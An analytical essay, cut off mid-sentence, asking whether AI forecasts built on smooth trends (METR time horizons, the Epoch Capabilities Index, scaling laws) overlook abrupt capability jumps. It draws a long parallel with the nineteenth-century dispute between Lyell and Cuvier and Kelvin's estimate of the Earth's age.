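# Do smooth-trend priors blind AI forecasters to abrupt discontinuities?

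## What a smooth-trend prior is and what counts as a discontinuity

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, and when. Most forecasters work from trends: they collect the scores of successive models, fit a line to them, and extend it to predict future scores, which statisticians call *extrapolation*. Suppose the scores have followed a straight line for six years and the next model lands far above it. The forecaster has to decide whether the new score is a measurement error, a single leap, the start of faster progress, or a sign that the trend was a curve from the beginning. It is harder to decide how likely such a score should have seemed beforehand.

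*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a mild case. In January 2026, the best model on one set of tests could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. That length had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, a trend that implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so Cotra made 24 hours her middle estimate, with a one-in-five chance each of less than about 15 hours and more than about 40. Within weeks, a new model scored about 12 hours. That measurement was extremely uncertain (the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but her December forecast already seemed too low to her.

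### Straight lines and priors

A chart like the one behind Cotra's forecast has a *logarithmic scale*, which spaces values by ratio, so the distance from 1 hour to 2 is the same as the distance from 10 to 20. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals curves upward on an ordinary chart but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, and the line's slope gives the *doubling time*. If $H_0$ is the starting value and $d$ the doubling time, the value after time $t$ is $H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$, and its base-2 logarithm rises by one every $d$.

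METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) shows how far-reaching a forecast from a smooth trend can be. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. It extended the trend and predicted that within five years AI agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

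A *prior* is what someone believes before new data arrive, expressed as probabilities. A *smooth-trend prior* is the belief that progress will continue along a smooth curve fitted to the past, with some allowance for scatter around it. In Cotra's forecast, the 24-hour estimate came mostly from the curve, and the range from 15 to 40 hours was the allowance for scatter.

Forecasters can have good evidence for their choice of curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential trend fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight-line or hyperbolic trend did, and METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no slowing. But all of these curves are smooth, so comparing them can show which fits best without showing whether a sudden step will come.

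### Four patterns that people confuse

Take an invented measure that doubles every year, and three ways in which the numbers might have gone instead.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Jump in year 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Slope change after year 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Hyperbolic curve | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 12.7 | 42.9 | 343 |

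A *break* is any lasting departure from a trend, whether a jump or a slope change. A *jump* is a sudden rise in the level of a measure, far above its previous trend. In the table, the value leaps from 8 to 128 and then goes back to doubling yearly. A *slope change* is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the table, the doubling time drops from a year to six months and stays there. Both series reach 512 by year 6, so someone who looked only in years 3 and 6 could not tell which had happened. The difference matters for forecasting because by year 7 the jump series has reached 1,024 and the slope-change series 2,048.

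AI progress can speed up without a discontinuity. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and saw no very large jump over that period.

A quantity can grow fast without a break in its trend. The exponential series multiplies by 64 in six years and stays on a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Hyperbolic growth is faster still, because the growth rate keeps rising. The hyperbolic values in the table follow $343/(7-t)^3$, where $t$ is the year. Each doubling takes about a fifth of the time remaining before year 7, so the doublings come faster and faster. The formula gives infinity at year 7, so no real quantity can follow the curve to its end. The yearly ratios rise from the start (1.6, then 1.7, then 2.0), but the final step, from 43 to 343, would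 look like a jump to anyone who had drawn a straight line through the first few points on a logarithmic chart.

Smooth change can also surprise people. Someone who sees the exponential series go from 4 to 8, and expects it to grow by another 4 each year, will predict 12, 16 and 20, but the actual values will be 16, 32 and 64. A customer who needs a value of at least 50 will find the product useless for five years and useful in the sixth. Both may speak of a sudden breakthrough because the forecaster's estimate or the product's usefulness to the customer changed suddenly, even though the measure kept doubling every year.

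### The size of a jump, in years

The usual definition of a *discontinuity* comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of cases from the history of technology. A discontinuity is a jump above the trend, measured by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In the table, the rise from 8 to 128 is four doublings, or four years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is three years.

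AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it represents at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, large if it represents at least 100, and robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. Those thresholds suit bridges and ships but are close to useless for a field that moves as fast as AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a long-run doubling time of 196 days. At that rate, one year of progress is a factor of 3.6 and ten years is a factor of about 400,000, so a model could land a hundred times above the trend line without counting as even a moderate discontinuity.

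Cotra's surprise is smaller than that. Going from five hours to twelve is about 1.3 doublings, or roughly 250 days of progress at the long-run rate, and it took two and a half months. The discontinuity is therefore a little under six months of progress. The old trend would have put the new model at about six and a half hours, which is inside the measurement's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was too rough to rule out that there was no jump.

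The number of years also depends on which curve the forecaster takes as the trend. AI Impacts examined the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876. Assuming a linear or exponential trend, it found eleven discontinuities of 10 to 100 years in one measure of size and six in another. When a hyperbola is fitted to the same records, none exceeds ten years. A hyperbolic trend also cuts the lead of the *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Anyone who chooses the curve afterwards can therefore make many jumps disappear, which is a good reason to hold forecasters to the curve they named in advance.

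A single event can also produce both kinds of break. In 1987 a new superconducting material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. The pace of progress also rose, from 0.41 degrees a year before the jump to 5.7 after it, according to AI Impacts.

### What the two main measures of AI progress measure

The five hours and twelve hours in Cotra's account are *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success. It does not measure the model's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

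METR builds the figure from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of the successful attempts. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, 29% of the 228 tasks lack usable timings, and an expert's value stands in. Each AI model then tries every task several times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

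$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects the model's ability and $\beta$ how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $t$ in minutes, $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 1$, the horizon is 64 minutes, and raising $\alpha$ to 7 doubles it. The 50% is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

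The fit does not use release dates, so the straight line on METR's chart is a finding. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the line, but they deny that equal steps along it mean equal gains. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could therefore move a model through that range and look like a jump.

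The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual points. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The original tasks run out at the top of the range, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours. METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

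The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, deals with a different difficulty. A benchmark, meaning a standard test for AI models, separates them only while they are middling at it; very weak models all score near 0% and very strong ones near 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore joins 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models that have taken several of them as the links. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, where the method first appeared, compare it to chess ratings, with a rating for each model and one for each test. The expected score is

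$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope, which governs how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On the one with the gentle slope, a model needs about 35 points of capability to go from a score of 20% to 80%; on the steep one it needs about 13. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of ten points is thus half the distance between those two models.

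Unlike an hour of human work, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index, but the ECI covers far more kinds of test. Neither scale has equal units the way a thermometer does. Gregory Lewis (2026) makes this complaint in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that without equal units nobody can say how big a "big leap" was. Expressing a leap as years of progress at the old rate only partly solves this problem, because that rate also depends on the scale.

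### Fast takeoffs can be continuous

Much of the argument about jumps in AI concerns takeoff, the future period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, defines a takeoff as fast if it lasts hours or days and slow if it lasts months or years. In a continuous takeoff, capability follows a smooth curve, and in a discontinuous one it jumps. The chapter treats speed and continuity as separate, and all four combinations are possible, though people often use "fast" and "discontinuous" interchangeably.

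The invented series shows why. If its columns are days, the hyperbolic curve takes capability from 1 to 343 in under a week without a break, so the takeoff is fast and continuous. If the columns are years, the series with a jump in year 4 is slow and discontinuous. CeSIA blurs its own distinction a little by describing continuity as a measure of "surprise", because a smooth curve can surprise people who were not watching it and a jump can be widely expected.

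### What it would mean for a forecaster to be blind

A smooth-trend prior is reasonable when jumps are rare, because a forecaster should then give them a low probability and will usually be right to do so. Calling the forecaster "blind" to jumps is a stronger criticism, and it has three parts that someone could check separately.

One way to be blind to a jump is to give it almost no probability, less than the evidence supports. The middle of a forecast doesn't show whether this has happened. A bell curve drawn through Cotra's percentiles on a logarithmic scale gives a year-end horizon of 384 hours, sixteen times her middle estimate, a probability of around one in a million. Another forecaster could accept the same three percentiles and still give a jump of that size a 1% chance.

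A forecaster can also be slow to accept a jump that has already happened. Some delay is sensible when the interval around a single point is as wide as 5.3 to 66 hours, but it becomes harder to defend as data accumulate. Simulations by Ho and colleagues provide a rough yardstick for slope changes. Their method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, although the simulated change was clean and had a single starting point.

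The last is that the forecaster does not look for causes of jumps. A fitted line doesn't show why a trend has been steady, so a forecaster must look elsewhere for what might change it. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures but not on a fourth, and as an explanation pointed to training methods that work best where a computer can check the answer. A forecaster could look for causes well and still give jumps too little probability, or look for them badly and still give jumps enough.

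Nineteenth-century geologists argued over a similar assumption. Charles Lyell explained the Earth's past by the processes he could see at work, acting no more strongly than they do today, while his opponents held that sudden, violent events had done much to shape the planet. Geologists eventually accepted some catastrophes, so their dispute is a record of what it takes to change the minds of people who expect slow, steady change.

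## What the geologists disagreed about

In 1788 the Scottish naturalist James Hutton published a theory in which land continually wears away and new land rises to replace it. Rivers and waves break rock down and carry the fragments out to sea. There they settle in layers, or *strata*, which harden, rise above the water and wear away in turn. At Jedburgh in southern Scotland, Hutton had found strata standing almost on end. Their tops were worn flat, and younger sandstone lay across them in level beds. The lower strata must have settled, hardened, tilted and worn down before the upper ones began to form. If rivers and waves had never worked faster than they do today, this took an immense time, and Hutton concluded that he could find "no vestige of a beginning, no prospect of an end".

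Georges Cuvier, the Paris anatomist who showed that species die out, described the same arrangement of rocks. He agreed that the tilted strata were older than the level ones and had once lain flat. But he thought something had tilted the older strata quickly, and that no process now at work on Earth could have done it.

### Cuvier's case against present causes

Cuvier worked from the order of the strata and the fossils in them. The species of shell changed from one group of strata to the next. In some places the remains of land animals lay under marine beds, and in others land or freshwater remains lay between two marine beds, so the sea must have come and gone several times. Cuvier argued in the essay that introduced his papers on fossil bones (1812) that most of these changes had been sudden. His favourite proof was the carcasses of large animals preserved in northern ice with their skin,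 hair and flesh. He reasoned that they must have frozen as soon as they died, or they would have rotted, and that they could not have lived in permanent frost, so the cold must have arrived at the moment they died. He was wrong that they could not have lived in permanent frost, because woolly mammoths were well suited to the cold.

Cuvier then considered how much each of the processes that change the land today could do. Rain and thaw loosen rock, rivers carry it away, and the sea undercuts cliffs and piles up sandbanks. All of these need existing mountains and cannot make new ones. Volcanoes do build mountains, but only out of lava, and he thought they did not move the strata they burst through. He dismissed the slow movements of the Earth's axis because he thought a slow cause could not produce a sudden effect. He found none of these processes sufficient to explain the old upheavals, so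 he concluded that their causes no longer operate.

That conclusion depends on the list being complete, and Cuvier had left out earthquakes that raise the land. He also proposed no other cause. He admitted that the search for vanished causes had led geologists to so many extravagant theories that outsiders laughed at the whole science.

The catastrophist Cuvier described many upheavals, most of them long before human history. He listed theories that allowed only a Creation and a Deluge among geology's outdated systems, so the common textbook portrayal of catastrophists as defenders of Noah's Flood is wrong about him. The link to the Bible came largely from Britain, where Robert Jameson, the Edinburgh professor who annotated the English edition of 1813, identified the latest of Cuvier's upheavals with the biblical flood. The English title, *Essay on the Theory of the Earth*, was also an addition,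 and a review of the time, reproduced on the Victorian Web, complained that the editor had taken a liberty with it.

William Buckland of Oxford argued in 1823 that certain deposits in the English Midlands were relics of the Flood. Chancellor writes in *Charles Lyell's Principles of Geology* that very few geologists agreed with him by 1830. Adam Sedgwick, a Cambridge geologist and clergyman who believed in catastrophes, publicly withdrew his support for the idea in 1831. Chancellor points out that Charles Lyell's history of geology still tied his living opponents to an old-fashioned scriptural geology that most of them had given up, which helped to keep that association alive.

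### Lyell's rule

The most influential reply to Cuvier was Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, published in three volumes between 1830 and 1833. Lyell's rule was to explain the Earth's past by "causes now in operation". For the rule to work, he had to show that such causes exist and are strong enough, given time, to explain that past.

Lyell supplied the process missing from Cuvier's list, the raising of land by earthquakes, which had happened in Chile as recently as 1822. He chose an engraving of three Roman columns at Pozzuoli, near Naples, for the front of his first volume. Chancellor describes the columns as 12 metres high, smooth for the lowest 4 metres and bored by marine molluscs for the next 3. The ground must have sunk until the sea covered the columns to the top of the bored section, and then risen again. This happened within sixteen centuries and did not topple the columns, so land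 can move a long way up and down without a convulsion.

Lyell also had an explanation for why the past looks violent. He asked readers to imagine someone who believes that two thousand years of a nation's history took only one hundred. Armies would seem to perish as soon as they assembled, and cities to fall into ruin as soon as they were built, because everything would appear to happen twenty times too fast. A geologist who underestimates the age of the Earth makes the same mistake and overestimates the rate of change. The argument is very good and must account for some of the violence that earlier geologists saw, but nobody in the 1830s could say how much, because nobody could date a rock in years.

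Most geologists could have accepted all of this. Lyell differed from them in insisting that present causes had never been stronger than they are now, and that the past had been no more violent than the present. In a letter of January 1829, quoted in Today in Science History's *Sir Charles Lyell Quotes on Geology*, he wrote that these causes had never acted "with different degrees of energy from that which they now exert". He accepted that violent events happen, and even counted the flooding of a large continent as part of the present order of nature, although nobody had witnessed one.

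He also denied that the Earth's history had a direction. He thought climates swung back and forth as the areas of land and sea changed, in a "great year" that might last millions of years, so corals could one day grow again inside the Arctic Circle. Fossils seemed to show fish coming before mammals, but Lyell blamed gaps in the record and predicted that mammals would turn up in much older rocks. Chancellor argues that Lyell clung to this view because a history without progress ruled out human evolution from animals, which his private notebooks show he greatly feared.

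### Four claims under one name

The two schools got their names from William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath who reviewed the *Principles* in 1832. He asked whether geological change had been "on a long average uniform" in intensity, or whether calm periods had alternated with bursts of catastrophe. He expected the question to divide geologists for some time into "Uniformitarians" and "Catastrophists" (the passage is in Today in Science History), and implied that Lyell was almost the only Uniformitarian.

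His names suggest a single disagreement. The historian Martin Rudwick and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later found four separate claims inside Lyell's "uniformity".

| Claim | What it means | How Lyell's critics responded |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity of law | The laws of nature are the same at all times and places | Nearly all accepted it |
| Uniformity of process (actualism) | Kinds of process known today explain the past | Cuvier rejected it; most British critics accepted it as a starting point |
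| Uniformity of rate (gradualism) | Change has always been slow and steady, at about today's intensity | They rejected it |
| Uniformity of state | The Earth changes without any overall direction | Most rejected it, because the fossils seemed to show a direction |

None of these claims implies any of the others. *Lyell, interrupted* (Dresow, 2026) quotes an illustration from an 1869 address by the biologist T. H. Huxley. A clock runs regularly, but someone could connect its striking hammer to a barrel of gunpowder and set the hammer to strike at irregular intervals. Every explosion would follow from the same laws and mechanism as the ticking in between. Huxley imagined one school of "clock-theorists" studying the pendulum and another studying the hammer.

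Real geologists held such mixed positions. Roderick Murchison, a friend of Lyell's, believed that the laws of nature were constant and, like Lyell, reasoned from the present to the past. But he thought the rocks recorded periods of much more intense geological activity than any human had experienced. He therefore accepted the first two rows of the table and rejected the third.

In 1965 Gould drew the distinction that geologists have used since. *Methodological uniformitarianism* is the working assumption that the laws of nature are constant. *Substantive uniformitarianism* is the theory that rates or conditions on Earth have stayed the same. Gould later counted uniformity of process as part of the method too. A geologist has to assume constant laws before she can infer anything from a cliff, so she cannot use the cliff to test that assumption. She can use it to test the theory about rates,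 for example by finding boulders that no flood on record could have moved. The theory can therefore be false while the method is sound. Gould thought that the method belonged to all of science and that the theory restricted geologists for no good reason, so geology could drop the word "uniformitarianism". Twentieth-century geologists eventually gave up strict gradualism but kept actualism.

### How the good arguments helped the bad ones

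Lyell's favourite evidence for his rule was its record of success. In the 1835 edition of the *Principles*, he described three old controversies. Naturalists argued for more than a century over whether fossil shells were animal remains or the work of some mysterious shaping power, and resolved the question by comparing them with living shellfish. They thought basalt had settled out of an ancient ocean until they compared it with the lava of active volcanoes. They attributed sea shells on mountain tops to a shrinking ocean until they found that land had risen and sunk in historical times while the ocean stayed level.

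These successes are real, and all of them concern the *kind* of process at work. Comparing basalt with lava shows that basalt was once molten, but not how often volcanoes erupted in the past or how much lava they produced. Yet Lyell then dismissed sudden mountain-building, bursts of volcanic energy and mass extinction as products of the same habit of guessing. A reader who had just seen three successes for actualism was likely to credit them to gradualism.

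Lyell argued in a similar way from the laws of nature. He wrote that people once regarded eclipses and earthquakes as prodigies, outside the regular course of nature, and later learned that fixed laws govern them. In the 1850 edition, he went within a few lines from uniform laws to suggesting that the same general causes may have been enough to produce everything in the Earth's crust. This could make believing in greater upheavals seem as mistaken as taking an eclipse for a prodigy.

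Sedgwick objected to this in 1831, in his presidential address to the Geological Society. He said Lyell had confused the unchanging laws of matter with the changeable results of their combination. Even if gravity never changes, we can't infer from that how large the largest flood was. Sedgwick thought that anyone who insisted nature had never combined its forces in ways we have not seen was measuring nature by "the poverty of our own knowledge".

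Gould accused Lyell of pulling a "fast one" by using a method that every scientist already accepted to bring doubtful claims about the world into geological orthodoxy. Dresow agrees that Lyell conflated different meanings of uniformity but denies that he fooled his contemporaries, since Sedgwick and Murchison saw the problem immediately. Dresow adds that strict uniformitarianism was a minority view in America and continental Europe for decades after Lyell's death. Lyell's logical slip was real but is easy to overstate, and the people best placed to notice it were specialists who had their own geological evidence to defend.

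### Unlimited force and unlimited time

Lyell's best argument for his rule is that a geologist who may invent a catastrophe of any kind and size can explain any rock, and so can never be proved wrong. He also has no reason to study the small changes going on around him. "Never was there a dogma more calculated to foster indolence", wrote Lyell, who complained that his opponents wanted to cut the Gordian knot instead of patiently untying it. This argument doesn't depend on constant rates. It is hard to fault as advice about what to try first, but it gives no grounds for saying that nothing larger than the changes we see today ever happened.

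Whewell noticed that the complaint also applied to Lyell, who could assume as much time as he liked, just as his opponents could assume as much force. In his history of the sciences, Whewell called it equally presumptuous to use either as protection against the other. If the evidence pointed to a sudden change, a duty to try known causes first was a poor reason to invoke "Time, with ten thousand earthquakes, to overturn and set on edge a ...".

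Murchison held that only forces "of infinitely greater intensity than those which now prevail" could have folded and raised the strata of the Alps. As the Darwin Correspondence Project recounts, Lyell replied in 1850 that nobody could judge the strength of the force without knowing how long it had acted. This was a fair point, but he then required his opponents to show that a slow process could never, in any series of ages, have had the same result. No observation could show that if the ages had no limit, so Lyell had made gradualism as hard to refute as the catastrophes he objected to.

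The catastrophists took the rock record literally. Where one set of fossils stopped abruptly and another began, they inferred an abrupt change in the Earth's history. Lyell had to suppose that the missing transitions had once existed and left no trace. He could have been right, but his explanation required an assumption that the catastrophists' more direct reading did not.

How direct the evidence seemed to geologists depended on where they had worked. In Sicily, Lyell saw strata in which the difference between fossil and living species disappeared, leaving no boundary between the ancient world and the modern one. According to Whewell, Lyell no doubt judged that geologists who had formed their first opinions there would never have believed in catastrophes wholly unlike present events. Cuvier, by contrast, had formed his opinions from rocks with conspicuous breaks.

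Lyell's rule could also make him reject a slow change. The Swedish naturalist Linnaeus and others had reported that land around the Baltic was rising out of the sea. Lyell mocked the idea, Chancellor says, because the region had no known earthquakes. A few years later he saw the evidence for himself and had to take it back. The land was rising by a process that Lyell had left out of his list of causes. Cuvier had made the same kind of mistake when he left earthquakes off his.

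### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

From the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, attacked Lyell's assumption of unlimited time. Mines get hotter with depth, which means that heat is flowing out of the Earth. The Earth must therefore once have been hotter, with more energy to drive volcanoes and earthquakes. Lyell had suggested that underground chemical reactions might renew the heat in an endless cycle, which Kelvin compared to a clock that winds itself forever. Because the Earth was losing heat, it could not have stayed equally active through unlimited ages, as Lyell's steady state required.

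Kelvin then calculated how long the cooling had taken. He treated the Earth as a mass of rock that began at a uniform temperature $T_0$ and lost heat only by conduction through a cold surface. The outer rock cools first and the chill spreads slowly inward, so the rise in temperature with depth becomes gentler as time passes. If $G$ is that rise near the surface, $\kappa$ the rate at which heat spreads through rock, and $t$ the time since cooling began, then

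$$G = \frac{T_0}{\sqrt{\pi \kappa t}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

Kelvin took a starting temperature of 7,000 degrees Fahrenheit, a rise of one degree for every 50 feet of depth, and a $\kappa$ of 400 square feet a year. The formula gives just under 98 million years. It squares both the temperature and the gradient, so modest errors in either change the result a great deal. In 1862 Kelvin allowed a range of 20 to 400 million years.

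Estimates based on the Sun's heat could allow even less time. In a letter of 2 November 1869, Lyell was "astounded at the coolness" of critics who treated the Sun as a cooling body and left geologists only 10 or 15 million years. He asked how they could know that nothing except meteors supplied it with energy. The two sides had switched positions. Lyell had told geologists to exhaust known causes before looking for others, but he was now defending his chronology with the possibility of an unknown one, while his critics reasoned strictly from the physics of their day.

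Lyell's suspicion was right, although he could not say what was missing. Nuclear fusion powers the Sun, and radioactive elements heat the inside of the Earth. Hot rock deep underground also flows very slowly and carries heat upward, which keeps the temperature gradient near the surface steep for far longer than conduction alone would. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than forty times Kelvin's central figure. The steady state was still wrong, because radioactive elements decay and the supply of heat inside the Earth has been falling since it formed. Kelvin was right that the Earth was running down but badly wrong about how long it had taken. In his 1862 essay on the Sun, he did write that its heat would fail within some millions of years unless there were sources nobody yet knew about.

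## Where AI forecasts assume continuity

"The trend will continue" can mean four different things, corresponding to the four claims in Lyell's "uniformity". Uniformity of law becomes the assumption that one equation describes both the past data and the forecast. Uniformity of process means that progress will keep coming from known kinds of sources, such as more computing power, more data and better training methods. Uniformity of rate means that the doubling time stays the same. In a field that keeps improving, uniformity of state means that the conditions under which people make progress do not change permanently. A forecast in which AI gradually takes over research from people, for instance, drops that assumption.

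Lyell's gradualism also combined the idea of constant speed with the idea that change has no sudden steps, which AI forecasts often separate. *Continuity* means only the absence of sudden steps, so progress can still accelerate in a continuous forecast.

### Straight lines

A forecaster who extends METR's time-horizon trend as a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that the doubling time is constant and that only the scatter of individual models around the line varies. Time is the only input, used as a proxy for chips, money and ideas, so the equation contains nothing that could cause a jump. Other researchers can then reuse the estimated doubling time as a fixed value. The code behind *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which compares frontier models with models trained on small budgets, sets it at 7.0 months and shifts the curve relating success to task length to the right at that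 rate, without changing the curve's shape.

Forecasters still have to choose how far back to fit the line. A doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses only the trend since 2024 and gets roughly tenfold a year. Starting from five hours, two years of growth gives about 54 hours at the slower rate and 500 at the faster one. The forecaster put two slope changes into the post's forecast by hand: the speedup in 2024 and a slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes a sizable share of computing budgets.

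*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index with two straight lines, one rising about 8 points a year until April 2024 and the other about 16 points a year afterwards. The doubled slope is a change in pace, not a leap, though the paper presents it as evidence of long quiet intervals interrupted by "phase-transition-like leaps". If the two lines meet at the break, a model released a month later on the new trend is only about two-thirds of a point above the old one.

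### S-curves and the missing breakthrough

METR had rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and concluded that the slowing might already have begun. They dated the curve's midpoint, where it is steepest, to 6 June 2025. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which suggests a ceiling of not much more than four hours. The 12-hour model that surprised Cotra appeared in the same month as the paper.

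The early midpoint is partly due to how Ge and colleagues fitted the curve. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. In their fit, missing a 150-minute horizon by 20 minutes counts 25 times as much as predicting 8 minutes for a model that managed 4, although the second prediction is wrong by a factor of two. The curve's shape therefore depends largely on the newest few models. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that continued exponential growth is also plausible.

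Their second model is more interesting, because it treats progress as the product of separate techniques. For a model released on date $d$, the time horizon is

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

where $b$ is the quality of the underlying language model, $r$ is the quality of its training to reason step by step, and the two $\gamma$s are constants. Models without reasoning lose the term in $r$. Both $b$ and $r$ follow S-curves, and Ge and colleagues put their midpoints at 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026. Overall progress therefore flattens once reasoning matures.

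A product of S-curves can look like an exponential. For example, if three techniques mature one after another and each initially grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) per unit of time $x$, their product initially grows as $e^{3x}$. When the first technique flattens, growth falls to about $e^{2x}$, then to $e^{x}$, and finally it stops. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of evenly spaced techniques. Growth slows gradually enough that someone with a few years of scattered data could easily fit a single exponential to it.

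The line will stay straight indefinitely only if researchers keep adding techniques. Ge and colleagues read METR's trend as a prediction that breakthroughs will continue to arrive, while their own model predicts a plateau if none does. Neither equation has a term for the arrival of a breakthrough. The S-curve model includes only two techniques, and adding a third would require rewriting the equation. It does allow one abrupt step, since the first model trained to reason gains the term in $r$ all at once. If $\gamma_2 r$ equalled 1 at that point, the horizon would double immediately. But the date of that step (September 2024) comes from the historical record, which can't supply the date of the next one.

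A forecaster could model breakthroughs by giving each year some probability of a new technique and a range for how much it adds. Some simulated futures would then contain jumps. Lyell's theory of steady change had a similar structure. He explained the rise of mountains by many abrupt earthquakes and assumed that their long-run average was constant.

### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* relates a model's error in training to the resources that went into it, so calendar time drops out. In its simplest form the error is

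$$L = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{a}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $C_0$ and $a$ are constants. With $a = 0.05$, close to the value that OpenAI researchers found for language models in 2020, doubling the computation cuts the error by about 3.4%, and multiplying it by 100 cuts it by about 21%. A company that suddenly used 100 times as much computation would produce a jump on a chart with dates along the bottom and an ordinary point on a chart with computation along the bottom.

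Google DeepMind researchers explicitly assumed this kind of continuity in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They assume that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, but make no such assumption about calendar time. If AI automates AI research, they see a significant chance of "a large discontinuous jump with respect to time", though capability would stay on trend relative to research effort, which would have greatly increased. Their assumption allows for sudden gains that are not too large, frequent or general. A radically different training method would probably follow its own scaling law, and they think it possible but unlikely that this law would start far above the old one.

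This is a careful position, but outsiders will struggle to test it. When AI does the research, a leap in capability also increases the research effort, so the leap may look smooth when the two are plotted together. Testing the position therefore requires measuring the research inputs separately. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited public records on 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. None of the closed 2026 models in the sample had a computation estimate.

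### Models of what drives progress

A trend in a score gives a date for human-level AI only if someone knows which score corresponds to it. Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report instead estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, starting from estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. She then projected when somebody could afford that much, given cheaper computation, better algorithms and larger budgets. Her median was 2052, with a 15% chance by 2036. Two years later she moved the median to 2040.

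The uncertainty in that forecast is mostly about how high the threshold is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the date by decades. For example, if affordable computation doubles every two and a half years, a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by 25 years. The forecast can therefore span an extremely wide range of dates without including any abrupt jumps.

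In 2023 Tom Davidson extended this approach with a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI. He forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. During those three years, *effective compute* (computation adjusted for better software) grows by a factor of 10,000, or more than twentyfold a year. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Inputs, automation and research output all change smoothly in Davidson's model, even when they change fast.

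The timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, let METR's trend itself accelerate. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes $d$ months, the whole infinite series takes
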